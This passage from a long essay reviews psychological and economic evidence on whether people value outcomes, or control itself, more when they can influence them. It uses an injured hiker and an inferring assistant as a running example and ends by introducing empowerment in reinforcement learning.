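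When a machine infers values from behaviour, the date of the observation could matter as much as the behaviour. Suppose the injured hiker from the earlier sections wanted to hike at a strength of 6 out of 10 before the injury, 9 in the first month after it, and 3 two years later (these numbers are invented). A machine that observes the first month finds daily physiotherapy, evenings spent reading about handcycles, and angry letters to the council about a locked gate. It infers that little else in the hiker's life matters as much, and may recommend an expensive adapted vehicle. A machine that observes the hiker two years later finds choir practice and infers only a mild interest in hiking. Both interpret the behaviour correctly for the weeks they observe, but their estimates differ by a factor of three.

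A rule that people care more about what they can influence would not help either learner. In the first month, the hiker has just lost most of their influence, so the rule would lower the estimated value of hiking when the hiker wants it most. After two years, the hiker wants it less and already acts accordingly, so applying the rule as well would risk counting the loss twice. A learner would do better to note how long ago the injury happened and whether the hiker still sees a way round it. But Rühs and colleagues point out that researchers know almost nothing about how long these processes take, so the learner could not correct precisely for the phase, and asking the hiker again in six months looks more promising than any formula.

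### Outcomes that nobody asked people about

The Bush–Gore study suggested that people find outcomes they cannot influence more attractive when those outcomes seem likely. Tom Pyszczynski found similar evidence in a lottery experiment published in 1982, which Kay and colleagues describe. People who believed they had a relatively high chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who believed their chance was low, but only when the prize was large.

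In the election study, Kay and colleagues gave each person one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts with an excellent record, ranging from a 51–43 win for Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 win for Bush. Republicans liked the idea of President Bush less as his chances fell, and minded the idea of President Gore less as Gore's chances rose. Democrats also liked the idea of President Gore less as his chances fell, but their warming to Bush as his chances rose was only marginal. For that last effect, the paper gives a test statistic of 16.83 and a p-value of 0.07, which cannot both be right.

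A forecast also tells people what other voters want, so people in the first study might have been following the crowd. The second study therefore used a decision made by a university's trustees. In it, 203 Stanford students read that there was a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or very small change in tuition fees. The more likely a large rise was, the less students minded it, and the more likely a large cut was, the more they welcomed it. Their ratings of small changes did not depend on the odds. However, the percentages did not work very well as a manipulation. A separate group of students rated the perceived likelihood at 4.26 for a 20% chance, 4.63 for 50% and only 6.00 for 80%, on a nine-point scale.

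Kay and colleagues looked for signs of reactance and found none. Their result seems to conflict with Brehm's, since a tuition cut became less attractive as it became less likely, while a record became more attractive as it became less available. To explain the difference, Laurin and colleagues proposed that people rationalise a restriction that is absolute, meaning certain, complete and permanent, and fight one that is not.

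In the first test, 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. One group read nothing else. A second also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely come into effect. A third read that the law would come into effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students who read that the law was definite favoured lower limits more, and those who read that it was probable favoured them less. These effects came from frequent drivers, with standardised coefficients of 0.41 for the definite law and −0.40 for the probable one, while infrequent drivers hardly reacted.

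The second experiment measured how much people valued the freedom itself. In it, 258 Americans rated how important it was to them to use a phone while driving and how much they would mind being unable to. These ratings fell when a ban was definite and rose when it was only probable. The rise was similar whether the ban was very likely or only somewhat likely. When participants read about the same bans in India, their ratings did not change significantly. This makes it hard to argue that a definite ban lowered ratings simply because participants took it as a sign that the law was sensible, since they could have drawn the same inference about India.

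Finality fits this pattern best. If likelihood explained it, people facing a very likely ban should have felt much like people facing a certain one, but the two groups reacted in opposite ways. Control in the strict sense does not explain it either, because the participants had no say in how officials voted.

Laurin's own explanation nevertheless comes close to perceived control. In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They’re Stuck With*, Laurin suggests that when there is a chance of beating a restriction, it makes sense for the brain "to make me want the restricted thing even more", because that motivates a fight. If this is right, people may most want the things they believe they could still save, and part of the original claim about control would still hold. The experiments can't settle this, because they varied whether the restriction had a gap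 but not whether participants could widen it. They were also small. The first had about 25 people per group, and the two main comparisons had p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 before the researchers separated out the frequent drivers.

Laurin then looked for rationalisation in the field, in three studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization*. Each concerned something that people already expected and that took effect on a known day. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers:

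| What took effect | Who answered | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on plastic water bottles, 2014 | 29 residents the day before, 50 others in the following week | The later group thought better of the ban |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios, 2015 | 127 smokers two days before, 121 others two days after | The later group played down how much they used to smoke in those places |
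| Donald Trump's presidency, 2017 | 621 Americans, each asked in December, just before the inauguration and just after | Nearly twice as many became more positive as became more negative |

In all of these cases, people's control did not change overnight, and the odds barely changed. Laurin thinks the trigger was "psychological realness", which the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* explains as the recognition that something is now an immediate part of one's life. The shift towards Trump appeared even among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and disapproved of how he had handled the inauguration.

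The first of the three studies is tiny and recruited people through a Facebook page. The second measured memory, and a smoker who plays down past smoking may still want to smoke on a patio as much as before. The third is the strongest because it followed the same people over time, but new presidents are often more popular at first, and people are not always good at noticing what has changed their minds. If the effect is real, a learner that surveyed people the week after a decision would overestimate how much they had wanted it the week before.

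### Things people will never use

Some of what people value seems to depend very little on their own situation. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), the economist John Krutilla observed that many people take satisfaction in knowing that part of North America remains wilderness, though they "would be appalled by the prospect of being exposed to it". Economists call this existence value, the worth of a thing to people who will never visit it, use it or profit from it. Krutilla raised it because it affects practical decisions, such as whether to dam a canyon. A planner who compares only the dam's electricity revenue with the most that visitors would pay to see the canyon leaves out everyone who would be sorry to lose it but never planned to visit.

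People's purchases reveal little about existence value because there is usually nothing to buy, so economists ask about it directly, in contingent valuation surveys. The best-known one followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues, working for the state of Alaska, interviewed 1,043 people across the United States, most of whom had never been to Alaska. The interviewers described a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years, then asked whether people would vote for it if it added a one-off $10, $30, $60 or $120, chosen at random, to their household's taxes. About two-thirds said they would at $10 and about a third at $120. The researchers estimated that the median household would pay about $31, or $2.8 billion for the country.

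Critics doubted that such sums measure anything people value. William Desvousges and colleagues, whose research Exxon funded, asked people how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were dying. Some read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The three groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Someone who values birds should presumably pay more to save a hundred times as many. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer such questions are buying the moral satisfaction of supporting a good cause. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman went further in 1994, arguing that respondents often have no preference to report and make one up during the interview.

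Defenders replied that the bird survey was a poor test. It also gave the three numbers as shares of the bird population, ranging only from "much less than 1%" to "about 2%", so the groups may reasonably have thought the problems were similar. In 1993, a panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow reviewed the method for the US government and concluded that careful surveys could produce figures reliable enough to be a starting point for courts assessing damages. James Murphy and colleagues (2005) later compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real, and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35. That exaggeration is tolerable, but researchers can only make the comparison for things they can sell or collect money for, which excludes most of what existence value covers.

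The surveys are weaker evidence about control than they first appear, because a question about a vote gives respondents a little control, at least in imagination. For most of them, it was probably the first they had ever had over the coast of Alaska. If people had to have control before they could care, most should have been unwilling to pay anything, but most agreed to $10. However, if Diamond and Hausman are right, respondents had no settled value until the interviewer asked, and the offer of control may have helped create one. The people who were upset by television pictures of oiled sea otters are better evidence that people can care without control, because nobody had offered them a vote.

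### Blocked values in whole societies

Communist governments in Eastern Europe restricted people's freedom for forty years, which no experimenter could do. After communism fell, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (1997) compared the values of teachers and students in nine Eastern European countries with those of teachers and students in twelve Western European ones. Participants rated a long list of values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Eastern Europeans gave less weight to autonomy, which covers both thinking for oneself and enjoying life, and more to hierarchy and to a group of values that includes security, order and tradition.

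Schwartz and Bardi explained this as adaptation, in which people give more weight to values their circumstances let them act on and less to values their circumstances block. Propaganda seems a less likely cause, because the regimes preached equality, yet Eastern Europeans gave egalitarian values less weight than Western Europeans did. However, Eastern and Western Europe also differed in wealth, religion and earlier history, and a comparison of 21 countries can only partly separate the effects of these differences from those of communism.

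So far this is the sour-grape effect on a large scale. But Schwartz and Bardi made an exception for security and material well-being, which people value more when they can't get enough of them. Someone who fears being robbed, for example, doesn't usually come to value safety less.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart built a theory of social change on this exception. His scarcity hypothesis was that people most value whatever is in relatively short supply. Around 1970, people surveyed in six Western European countries chose the two most important of four goals for their country: maintaining order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. Inglehart called those who chose the first two materialists and those who chose the last two postmaterialists. Materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by more than ten to one among people over 65, but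 the two groups were about equal in size among the youngest adults.

The oldest respondents had lived through two world wars and the Depression, but by 1970 they lived in the same prosperous countries as their grandchildren. Inglehart therefore added a second hypothesis, that people's basic priorities largely reflect the conditions they grew up in. On this view, a pensioner worries about prices because of shortages that ended decades earlier, and a learner could not predict that worry from what the pensioner can or can't control now.

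His measure was flawed because its list included inflation but not unemployment. Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt showed in 1991 that when unemployment replaced inflation as the main economic worry, people stopped choosing "fighting rising prices" and the index classified more of them as postmaterialists, though they may have been no less worried about money. The difference between old and young is too large for this flaw to explain fully, but short-term changes in the index are suspect.

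Scarcity can also make people willing to pay more for an additional amount of something without changing how much they value it overall. A thirsty person will pay more for the next glass of water than someone standing beside a lake, though the two may agree about how important water is. This may fully explain an experiment mentioned in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (1975), in which people valued nylon stockings more when they were scarce. Answers to Inglehart's question can be read the same way, because people choosing goals for their country may choose whatever it needs more of. Schwartz and Bardi asked about guiding principles in life. Those answers seem less likely to reflect what people need more of at the moment, but people may still give high ratings to whatever is currently on their minds.

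### What sets the direction

Part of the difference between security and autonomy may be that people can find substitutes for autonomy more easily. A person who can't speak freely in public can put their energy into family, music or an allotment, as many people in Eastern Europe did. Nothing can replace food or physical safety. If devaluing a blocked goal depends on having a substitute, as the Facebook experiment hints, then goals people cannot replace should stay important when blocked. This is a guess based on a three-day study of social media and a comparison of continents, and it needs a direct test.

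For goals that people can replace, the evidence suggests that they tend to want an option more if they once took it for granted and still see a way to keep it, and less if the loss looks final. This might also explain why tuition fees and elections produced no reactance even at odds well short of certainty. Few people think they are personally free to decide a university's fees or who becomes president, so they had no freedom to defend.

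People must also notice that they are losing something. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they were preoccupied. How much the hiker wants the hills could therefore depend partly on what other people say. A surgeon who says "you will probably not walk uphill again" may leave the hiker wanting the hills more than one who says "you will not". An assistant that mentions handcycles two years later may revive a wish that had faded, and it would be wrong to record that the hiker had held that wish all along.

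## Does gaining control make an outcome worth more, or is control itself what people value?

Suppose the injured hiker gets an off-road handcycle and starts planning a trip to the ridge. Offering the hiker a lift would help show whether they now value the ridge more or simply enjoy having control. If they value the ridge more, they should also be keener than before to have a friend drive them there. If they value control, they should care a great deal about how they get there, but no more than before about the view.

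Experiments on gaining control rarely include anything like the lift. Most either test whether people like a thing more after choosing it, or hold the prize fixed and measure how much people will pay to make the decision themselves.

### Liking what one has chosen

Jack Brehm, who later proposed the theory of reactance, published the best-known experiment on chosen outcomes in 1956. In the standard version, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two that they like about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower, which psychologists call the spreading of alternatives. Researchers have commonly explained this as a way of reducing cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash (Lee and Holyoak, 2023). On this explanation, someone who turns down a toaster they liked feels better if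 they decide it wasn't very good.

Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this design would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. When ratings are noisy, a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed, and the second rating then looks like a change of mind. The handgrip experiment with snacks had to deal with the same problem.

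Chen and Risen illustrate this with an experiment on four-year-olds. Each child chose between two stickers they had rated equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third they had also rated equally. The children took the rejected sticker only 37% of the time. The experimenters had expected 50%, and concluded that rejecting the sticker had made it less attractive. But if each child had a slight, fixed order of preference among stickers A, B and C, children who rejected B should take it about a third of the time without changing their minds. A child who picks A over B must have the order ABC, ACB or CAB, and C ranks above B in two of these three.

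To find out how much of the spreading is real, Chen and Risen asked 80 people to rank 15 art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and half chose after it. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places among people who chose before the second ranking and by 1.75 places among those who chose after it, even though the later choice couldn't have affected either ranking. The difference between the groups was not significant. In a second experiment, 100 people knew they would get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 places among those who chose before the second ranking and 0.94 among those who chose after it, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.06).

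Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, though part of the result can be recovered. The experiments with prints don't depend on the proof. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and still found spreading in their ratings. The spreading was larger after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern researchers had taken as a sign of dissonance.

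Studies that avoid the artefact still find an effect, but a smaller one. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies, with 2,191 participants, and estimated the effect at 0.40 standard deviations (95% interval 0.32 to 0.49). An earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies had estimated it at 0.61. Choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat, though perhaps not when money is involved. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports a large preregistered experiment, with real incentives, that found no such effect for decisions under risk. This may be because a gamble's odds and prizes give people little to reconsider, while they can notice new things in a painting.

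Even if the effect is real, it is weak evidence about control, because the participant had equal control over both prints. If being able to get a thing made it worth more, the rejected print should also have gained value, but it lost value.

A more useful comparison is between choosing for oneself and having someone else choose. In one experiment that Izuma and Murayama review, people thought they were picking between two holiday destinations whose names flashed up too briefly to read. The flashes were strings of nonsense letters. People's ratings rose for the destinations they believed they had picked, but did not change when a computer had picked. The result was significant only on a one-tailed test, so it needs support from other methods. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) provides some. It uses the finding that people often fail to notice when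 they get the opposite of what they chose, and then defend it as their choice. In its experiments, believing they had chosen something was enough to make people like it better later. If this is right, believing that one chose something adds to its value even when the belief is false.

### Learning more from one's own choices

People may also overvalue what they choose because of how they learn. In most models of learning by trial and error, a person expects a certain reward, then moves that expectation part of the way towards the reward they get. The difference between the expected and actual reward is called the reward prediction error. Cockburn, Collins and Frank argue in *A Reinforcement Learning Mechanism Responsible for the Valuation of Free Choice* that the brain gives these errors more weight after actions people choose themselves, and that people's preference for free choice is a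 by-product of this. They support this with behavioural, computational and genetic evidence.

Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2020) found that after free choices, people learned more from outcomes that confirmed they had chosen well than from outcomes that suggested they had chosen badly. After forced choices, they showed no such bias. In a summary titled *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices*, the École normale supérieure in Paris takes this to mean that people interpret events differently depending on how controllable their surroundings seem.

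Suppose, for example, that a slot machine pays £1 half of the time. Someone the casino makes play it moves their estimate of what a play is worth 20% of the way towards each result, so their estimate settles around 50p. Someone who picks the machine freely moves 30% of the way after a win but only 10% after a loss. Their estimate settles around 75p, because at that point a win raises it by 7.5p and a loss lowers it by the same amount.

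The second player overestimates how much the machine pays, but does not necessarily value each pound more. So if biased learning explains why people prefer to choose, they expect more from an outcome when they have control, but the outcome itself is worth no more to them.

Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues (2023) report evidence against this explanation in *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes*. In each round of their task, people first decided between a free option, which let them pick one of two abstract images, and a forced option, in which the computer picked the image for them. Each image paid a reward with a fixed probability. When the forced image paid as often as the better of the two free ones, people took the free option 64% of the time. In a second experiment, people also estimated how often each image paid. They estimated 70% to 73% for the better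 free image, which actually paid 75% of the time, and they were no less accurate about free images than about forced ones.

So people's stated beliefs, at least, were not inflated. Munuera and colleagues then compared two ways of adding a taste for choice to a learning model. In one, people lean towards the free option. In the other, every reward they win by choosing freely counts for a little more than its face value. The second model fitted people's behaviour better, which suggests that the extra value attaches to the result of choosing as well as to the act. But the researchers admit that such a bonus is hard to distinguish in practice from the biased learning that Chambon's team described.

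### The same prize with and without control

The sour-grape experiments left open what happens when the odds stay fixed and only a person's control changes. Stolz, Müller-Pinzler and colleagues (2020), in *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics*, tested this with perceived control. Forty people played a game on a grid of coloured squares for 20 cents a win. Depending on the round, they clicked a grey square to start a gamble, tried to pick the right one of two colours, or tried to find the brightest square within a colour. The researchers had fixed the results in advance, so people won half the time whatever they did.

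People felt more in control when they picked a colour than when they started the gamble, and much more in control when they searched for the brightest square. The more control they felt, the more a win improved their happiness and pride compared with not winning. Searching for the brightest square instead of picking a colour had a bigger effect on pride than on happiness. The money and the odds stayed the same, so these results are direct evidence that people experience an outcome as more valuable when they feel more in control of it.

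But the prize was arguably not the same, because people who win a test of eyesight also learn that their eyes are good, whereas winning a gamble teaches them nothing about themselves. Sjåstad's experiments had the reverse problem, since the false feedback both lowered people's odds and hurt their pride. To separate the effect of control from that of pride, researchers would need a task that people fully control but that is too easy to be proud of.

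In a further experiment, 50 people chose between the brightness game and the colour game, with different amounts of money on offer. They chose the brightness game 58% of the time. It offered €1.03 on average when they chose it, compared with €1.19 for the colour game when they chose that, so they accepted about 13% less to play the game they felt they controlled. Some thought they were more likely to win the brightness game, but the preference remained after Stolz and colleagues adjusted for that. People whose pride rose more with control also gave up more money for it.

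### What people pay to decide for themselves

Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured more directly how much money control is worth to people. Fifty people in London guessed which of two coloured shapes would pay £10, and the researchers told them to look for rules, if there were any. There were none, so everyone was right half the time. After 120 rounds, people could let a computer "advisor" make each new guess, with its success rate and fee shown on the screen. In half the rounds, people were trying to avoid losing £10 rather than to win it.

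A guess was worth £5 on average, so someone who cared only about money would have delegated whenever the advisor was worth more than that, which was half of the time. Participants delegated 29% of the time. They kept the guess in nearly half of the rounds where delegating would have paid better, and delegated in only 5% of the rounds where it would have paid worse. An advisor had to be worth £8.15 before the average participant was as likely to delegate as to guess, which is slightly more than a free advisor that was right 80% of the time would have been worth.

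Overconfidence explains some of this, since participants thought they guessed right 57% of the time. Adjusting for each person's belief about their own accuracy reduced the average premium from £3.15 to £2.50, and the average premium for losses from £4.18 to £3.53. The premium for losses persisted even though people who choose badly have only themselves to blame, and a wish to avoid regret should have pushed them towards delegating.

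Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that participants knew they were paying for control, because the participants estimated quite accurately how often they had made the right decision about delegating. This doesn't quite follow, because a person may know that they get about three in four of these decisions right without knowing that nearly all of their mistakes are refusals to delegate. The premium may also include more than the value of control, since some participants may have doubted the advertised success rates and others may have found guessing more fun than watching a message that said the advisor was choosing.

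David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler had earlier avoided the computer advisor by letting people bet either on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. Based on their beliefs about the chances of each, people should have bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. Kainan Wang and Mauricio Delgado (2019) instead varied the money on offer until people were equally likely to take control of a game and to give it up, and used the gap between the two offers as the subjective value of control. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain area involved in judging what things are worth, varied with this value.

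| Experiment | What control meant | What people gave up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Betting on one's own quiz answer instead of a partner's | 8% to 15% of expected earnings |
| Stolz and colleagues | Playing a game of eyesight instead of picking a colour | About 13% of the payoff |
| Munuera and colleagues | Picking an image instead of taking the computer's | A 75% chance of reward was as attractive as an 88% chance without choice |
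| Wang and Delgado | Playing a game with control instead of without it | Control added about 30% to an option's value |
| Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues | Guessing instead of using an advisor | £2.50, on a guess they thought was worth about £5.70 |

These figures all put the price above zero but otherwise have little in common. The stakes were also small. Someone who gives up 16 cents to play a more absorbing game might not give up 13% of their salary for a more absorbing job. Munuera's participants received a fixed sum and a bonus for doing the task correctly, rather than money for each reward, so giving up rewards did not directly reduce their pay.

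### Choices that make a difference

Having a choice is different from having control. In *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control*, Ly, Wang and colleagues (2019) distinguish three things that can make people feel in control: the opportunity to choose, how much their actions affect outcomes, and how often they succeed. A diner who can order any of twelve dishes has a choice, but has no control over the meal if the kitchen serves soup whatever they order.

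Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, measured the part that the diner lacks. Instrumental divergence is how far the available actions differ in the outcomes they are likely to produce. For two actions it is

D = ½ Σ P₁(o) log₂[P₁(o) / M(o)] + ½ Σ P₂(o) log₂[P₂(o) / M(o)]

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities of outcome o under each action, M(o) is the average of the two, and the sums run over all the outcomes.

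One slot machine gives a blue token with probability 0.7 and a red one with probability 0.3. A second gives green with probability 0.7 and red with probability 0.3. The average probability of blue is 0.35, so blue adds 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.35) = 0.7 to the first sum. Red adds nothing, because it is equally likely on both machines. Green adds 0.7 to the second sum in the same way, and D is the average of the two sums, 0.7 bits. D would be 0 if the machines were identical and 1 if they never gave the same token. The measure is closely related to empowerment. D does not depend on what the tokens are worth, so two actions can have high divergence and equal value.

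In the first experiment, 24 students played with imaginary money in an imaginary casino. They chose a room and then had to use its two machines for six plays. Some rooms had two identical machines, and others had two different ones, as in the example. When all the machines paid the same on average, students preferred the rooms with different machines.

In other rounds, the tokens' values made one room pay more than the other. The researchers calculated that the mixed room then paid $1.95 a play, while a room with identical machines paid either $2.30 or $1.60. Students strongly preferred the mixed room to the $1.60 room but showed no clear preference between it and the $2.30 room. Mistry and Liljeholm take this as a sign that students gave up money for control.

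The payoffs allow a more mundane explanation. The $1.95 is the average of a machine that paid $2.30 and one that paid $1.60, and students didn't have to use both. A student who stuck to the better machine would have earned $2.30 a play in the mixed room too. Someone who wanted only money would have been indifferent between the mixed room and the $2.30 room, and would have preferred the mixed room to the $1.60 room. The students' choices roughly fit this pattern.

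The same explanation could apply to the rounds in which all the machines paid equally. The tokens' values sometimes changed after students had committed to a room, and only those in a mixed room could respond by switching machines, so the mixed room was a sensible choice for anyone who expected a change.

The second experiment, with another 24 students, tested whether people had simply liked the variety of tokens in the mixed rooms. In each round, students would play one of the rooms themselves, and a computer would play the other by alternating between its machines. A mixed room gave as much variety when the computer played, but students then showed no preference for it. They also cared more about playing for themselves when the machines differed than when they were identical.

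This makes variety an unlikely explanation. Usefulness could still explain the preference, because nobody gains anything by choosing between identical machines. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the tokens' values had never changed. Their results show that people want control that makes a difference, but not that people would still want it if the difference could never benefit them.

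### When people give up the choice

Munuera's third experiment comes closer to testing control that could not benefit anyone. Every image, whether freely chosen or forced, gave a reward 75% of the time, so choosing could not increase a person's rewards. People still took the free option 69% of the time.

Munuera and colleagues then reduced people's control by having the computer, in some blocks, replace the image a person had picked with the other one 15% or 30% of the time. If people wanted choice for the sake of control, their preference for the free option should have weakened. It fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, which was not significant. The one clear change was that people who had just taken the forced option were less likely to go back to choosing when the computer swapped images more often.

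People who were already choosing kept choosing. After an ordinary round, they were more likely to pick the same image again if it had paid. After a swap, they tended to repeat their original pick whether or not the substituted image had paid. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. It could also be a reasonable response, since the result gave them little information about the image they had wanted. Either way, people who get the image they pick 70% of the time still have a good deal of control, so the experiment can't show what would happen if they had almost none.

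Attitudes to risk explained more of the variation between people. In the first experiment's most extreme condition, the forced image always gave a reward, while the free option contained one image that always did and another that never did. The free option could therefore never give more rewards than the forced one, and people who took it missed about 1% of their rewards by picking the wrong image. On average, people still took the free option 66% of the time.

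But 16 of the 58 participants behaved as if they were giving extra weight to the worst possible outcome. Most of them liked choosing when both of the images they could pick paid equally, but stopped liking it as one image got worse, even though they rarely or never picked that image. This pattern is hidden in the average because other participants' preference for choosing grew over the same conditions. Nearly all of the cautious participants still seemed to place some extra value on rewards they had chosen, but their worry about making a mistake could outweigh it. Someone who hands a decision to a doctor or an adviser may therefore value control but be afraid of using it badly.

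### Do people think choosing improves their odds?

People might pay to choose because they think choosing makes them more likely to win, even when it can't. The psychologist Ellen Langer called this the illusion of control. In an experiment she published in 1975, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Those who had chosen their own ticket later wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, compared with $1.96 for those who had been handed one.

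Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people to test whether choosing makes people feel more likely to get what they want. It rarely did, unless choosing really improved their chances. The few apparent exceptions arose because some people already believed that the identical options were different.

Suppose 100 people can win a prize that is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Eighty of them know this. The other 20 each think one box has a 70% chance and the other 30%. If everyone chooses a box, those 20 all take the one they favour, and the average estimate of winning is 54%. If a researcher assigns the boxes at random, half of the 20 get the box they favour and half get the other, so the average is 50%. Choosing appears to raise people's confidence by four percentage points, although nobody has changed their mind. Chen and Risen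 found the same kind of mistake in the experiments on liking, where choices revealed preferences that people already had.

These results make it harder to dismiss the premium people place on control as a misunderstanding of the odds. Participants in the experiment with shapes slightly overrated their guessing, but the researchers had invited them to look for rules, and the premium remained when their beliefs were taken into account. But the results also undermine the idea that a meaningless choice reassures people that things will turn out well. Langer's office workers may have wanted more money for their tickets because they had grown attached to them, or because they would have felt foolish if a ticket they had picked and then sold had won.

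### Control at work

Laboratory games last about an hour, but years of having control may affect what people value. Ly and colleagues describe research in which young monkeys that could control the delivery of treats later coped more actively with stress. Monkeys that had received treats regardless of what they did were more anxious and explored less in new situations.

For adults, the main source of such experience is often a job. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler studied occupational self-direction, the use of initiative and independent judgement at work. A job allows more of it when the work is complex and varied and the boss does not watch closely. In 1964, their interviewers questioned a representative sample of 3,101 employed civilian men in the United States. Kohn found that fathers with more self-direction at work put more weight on their children thinking for themselves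 and less on obedience.

This pattern could appear even if jobs didn't change men's outlook, because men who value independence look for independent jobs and may be more likely to get them. To separate the two effects, Kohn and Schooler interviewed 687 of the men again in 1974. They fitted a statistical model in which job conditions could affect a man's outlook and his outlook could affect his job, holding constant both as they were ten years earlier. They also used several questions for each trait and estimated how much of the variation in the answers was noise, because random errors could otherwise have looked like real change over the decade.

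They found that men whose jobs gave them more self-direction became more self-directed in outlook, and that men with a more self-directed outlook moved over time into jobs with more freedom. Schooler, Mesfin Mulatu and Gary Oates studied the sample again about twenty years later and found that work had similar effects on older workers.

This is better evidence than a single survey, but a model can estimate effects in both directions only if some factors influence a man's job without directly influencing his outlook, and others do the reverse. Data like these can't fully confirm that. A divorce or therapy between the interviews could also have changed both his job and his outlook.

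The outcome measure, self-directed outlook, was also broad, combining attitudes to authority, personal moral standards, trust, fatalism and self-confidence. A man can become less fatalistic because he has gained influence over his life, without wanting influence more than before. Jeylan Mortimer and Jon Lorence (1979) measured values more directly in a ten-year study of male graduates. Those with more autonomy at work came to care more about the intrinsic rewards of a job, such as the chance to use their abilities.

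If Kohn and Schooler are right, people come to want control itself more as they exercise it, and those who have had little may not ask for much. This fits Schwartz and Bardi's finding that Eastern Europeans, after decades of communism, gave relatively low weight to autonomy. By contrast, people value food and safety more when they are short of them.

### Would the hiker accept the lift?

Most of this evidence is about how much people value control, not the outcome. The table shows what people gave up to be in charge when somebody or something else could have won them the same kind of prize. Kohn and Schooler studied how people's attitude to independence changes, not whether men with freer jobs value their wages more.

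People come to like a print a little more after choosing it, but choosing it seems to matter more than being able to get it. In the experiments by Stolz and Munuera, people seem to have valued a reward more when they thought they had brought it about themselves. That extra value would presumably disappear if someone else delivered the reward. None of these experiments measured how much people who had been given control over something would enjoy it if it came to them another way.

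So the handcycle would most likely make the hiker keen to ride to the ridge, but not much keener on the view. Years of riding might change that, since people can grow fond of a place they visit every week. But an assistant that saw the hiker set out every Saturday and inferred that they loved the view might book them a seat on the cable car, and they might well turn it down because they wanted to ride there themselves.

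## How does reinforcement learning measure control, and do people seek what it measures?

Experiments on choice measured how much people valued whatever control the experimenter offered, such as betting on a quiz answer or picking a slot machine. Researchers in reinforcement learning wanted a measure that would work for any agent in any setting, because an agent that learns by collecting reward has nothing to guide it when no reward is in sight. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed that such an agent should seek situations in which its actions most affect what it later senses. They noted that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as rank does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Othello players had similarly learned to judge positions by how many moves were open to them.

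Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even if they have no bottle to open and have never worked out how a corkscrew would affect the rest of their lives.

### Information from actions to outcomes

The mathematics of empowerment comes from the theory of communication. Suppose a passenger in a lift that serves four floors presses a floor button at random, and a friend who can't see the buttons watches where the lift stops. If the lift works, the friend can tell which button the passenger pressed. Finding out by asking would take two yes-or-no questions, so the friend has gained 2 bits of information. If the lift always goes to the ground floor, the friend learns nothing about which button the passenger pressed.

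Mutual information is the average amount that the outcome tells an observer about the action:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the action and S′ is the outcome. H(S′) is the entropy of the outcome, which is how uncertain someone is about it before they know the action. H(S′ | A) is how uncertain they remain once they know the action. For the working lift, the difference is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. A broken lift that picks floors at random offers as much variety but no control. Its difference is 2 − 2 = 0 bits, because knowing which button was pressed doesn't help anyone predict the floor.

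Mutual information also depends on how the passenger behaves. Someone who always presses the button for the third floor sends no information, even in a lift that works perfectly. Klyubin and colleagues therefore used the channel capacity, which is the mutual information under the most informative way of choosing actions. An agent's empowerment in situation s is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

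where p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. It measures what the agent could do, whatever it goes on to do. Instrumental divergence, the measure in the experiment with slot machines, is the same calculation with two actions fixed at equal probability.

The maximum matters when many actions have the same effect. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have one effect and the last another. If the agent chose all 100 equally often, the outcome would nearly always be the same and would carry only about 0.08 bits. But the agent has two distinct options, and if it chose the last action half of the time, the outcome would carry 1 bit.

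### A small room

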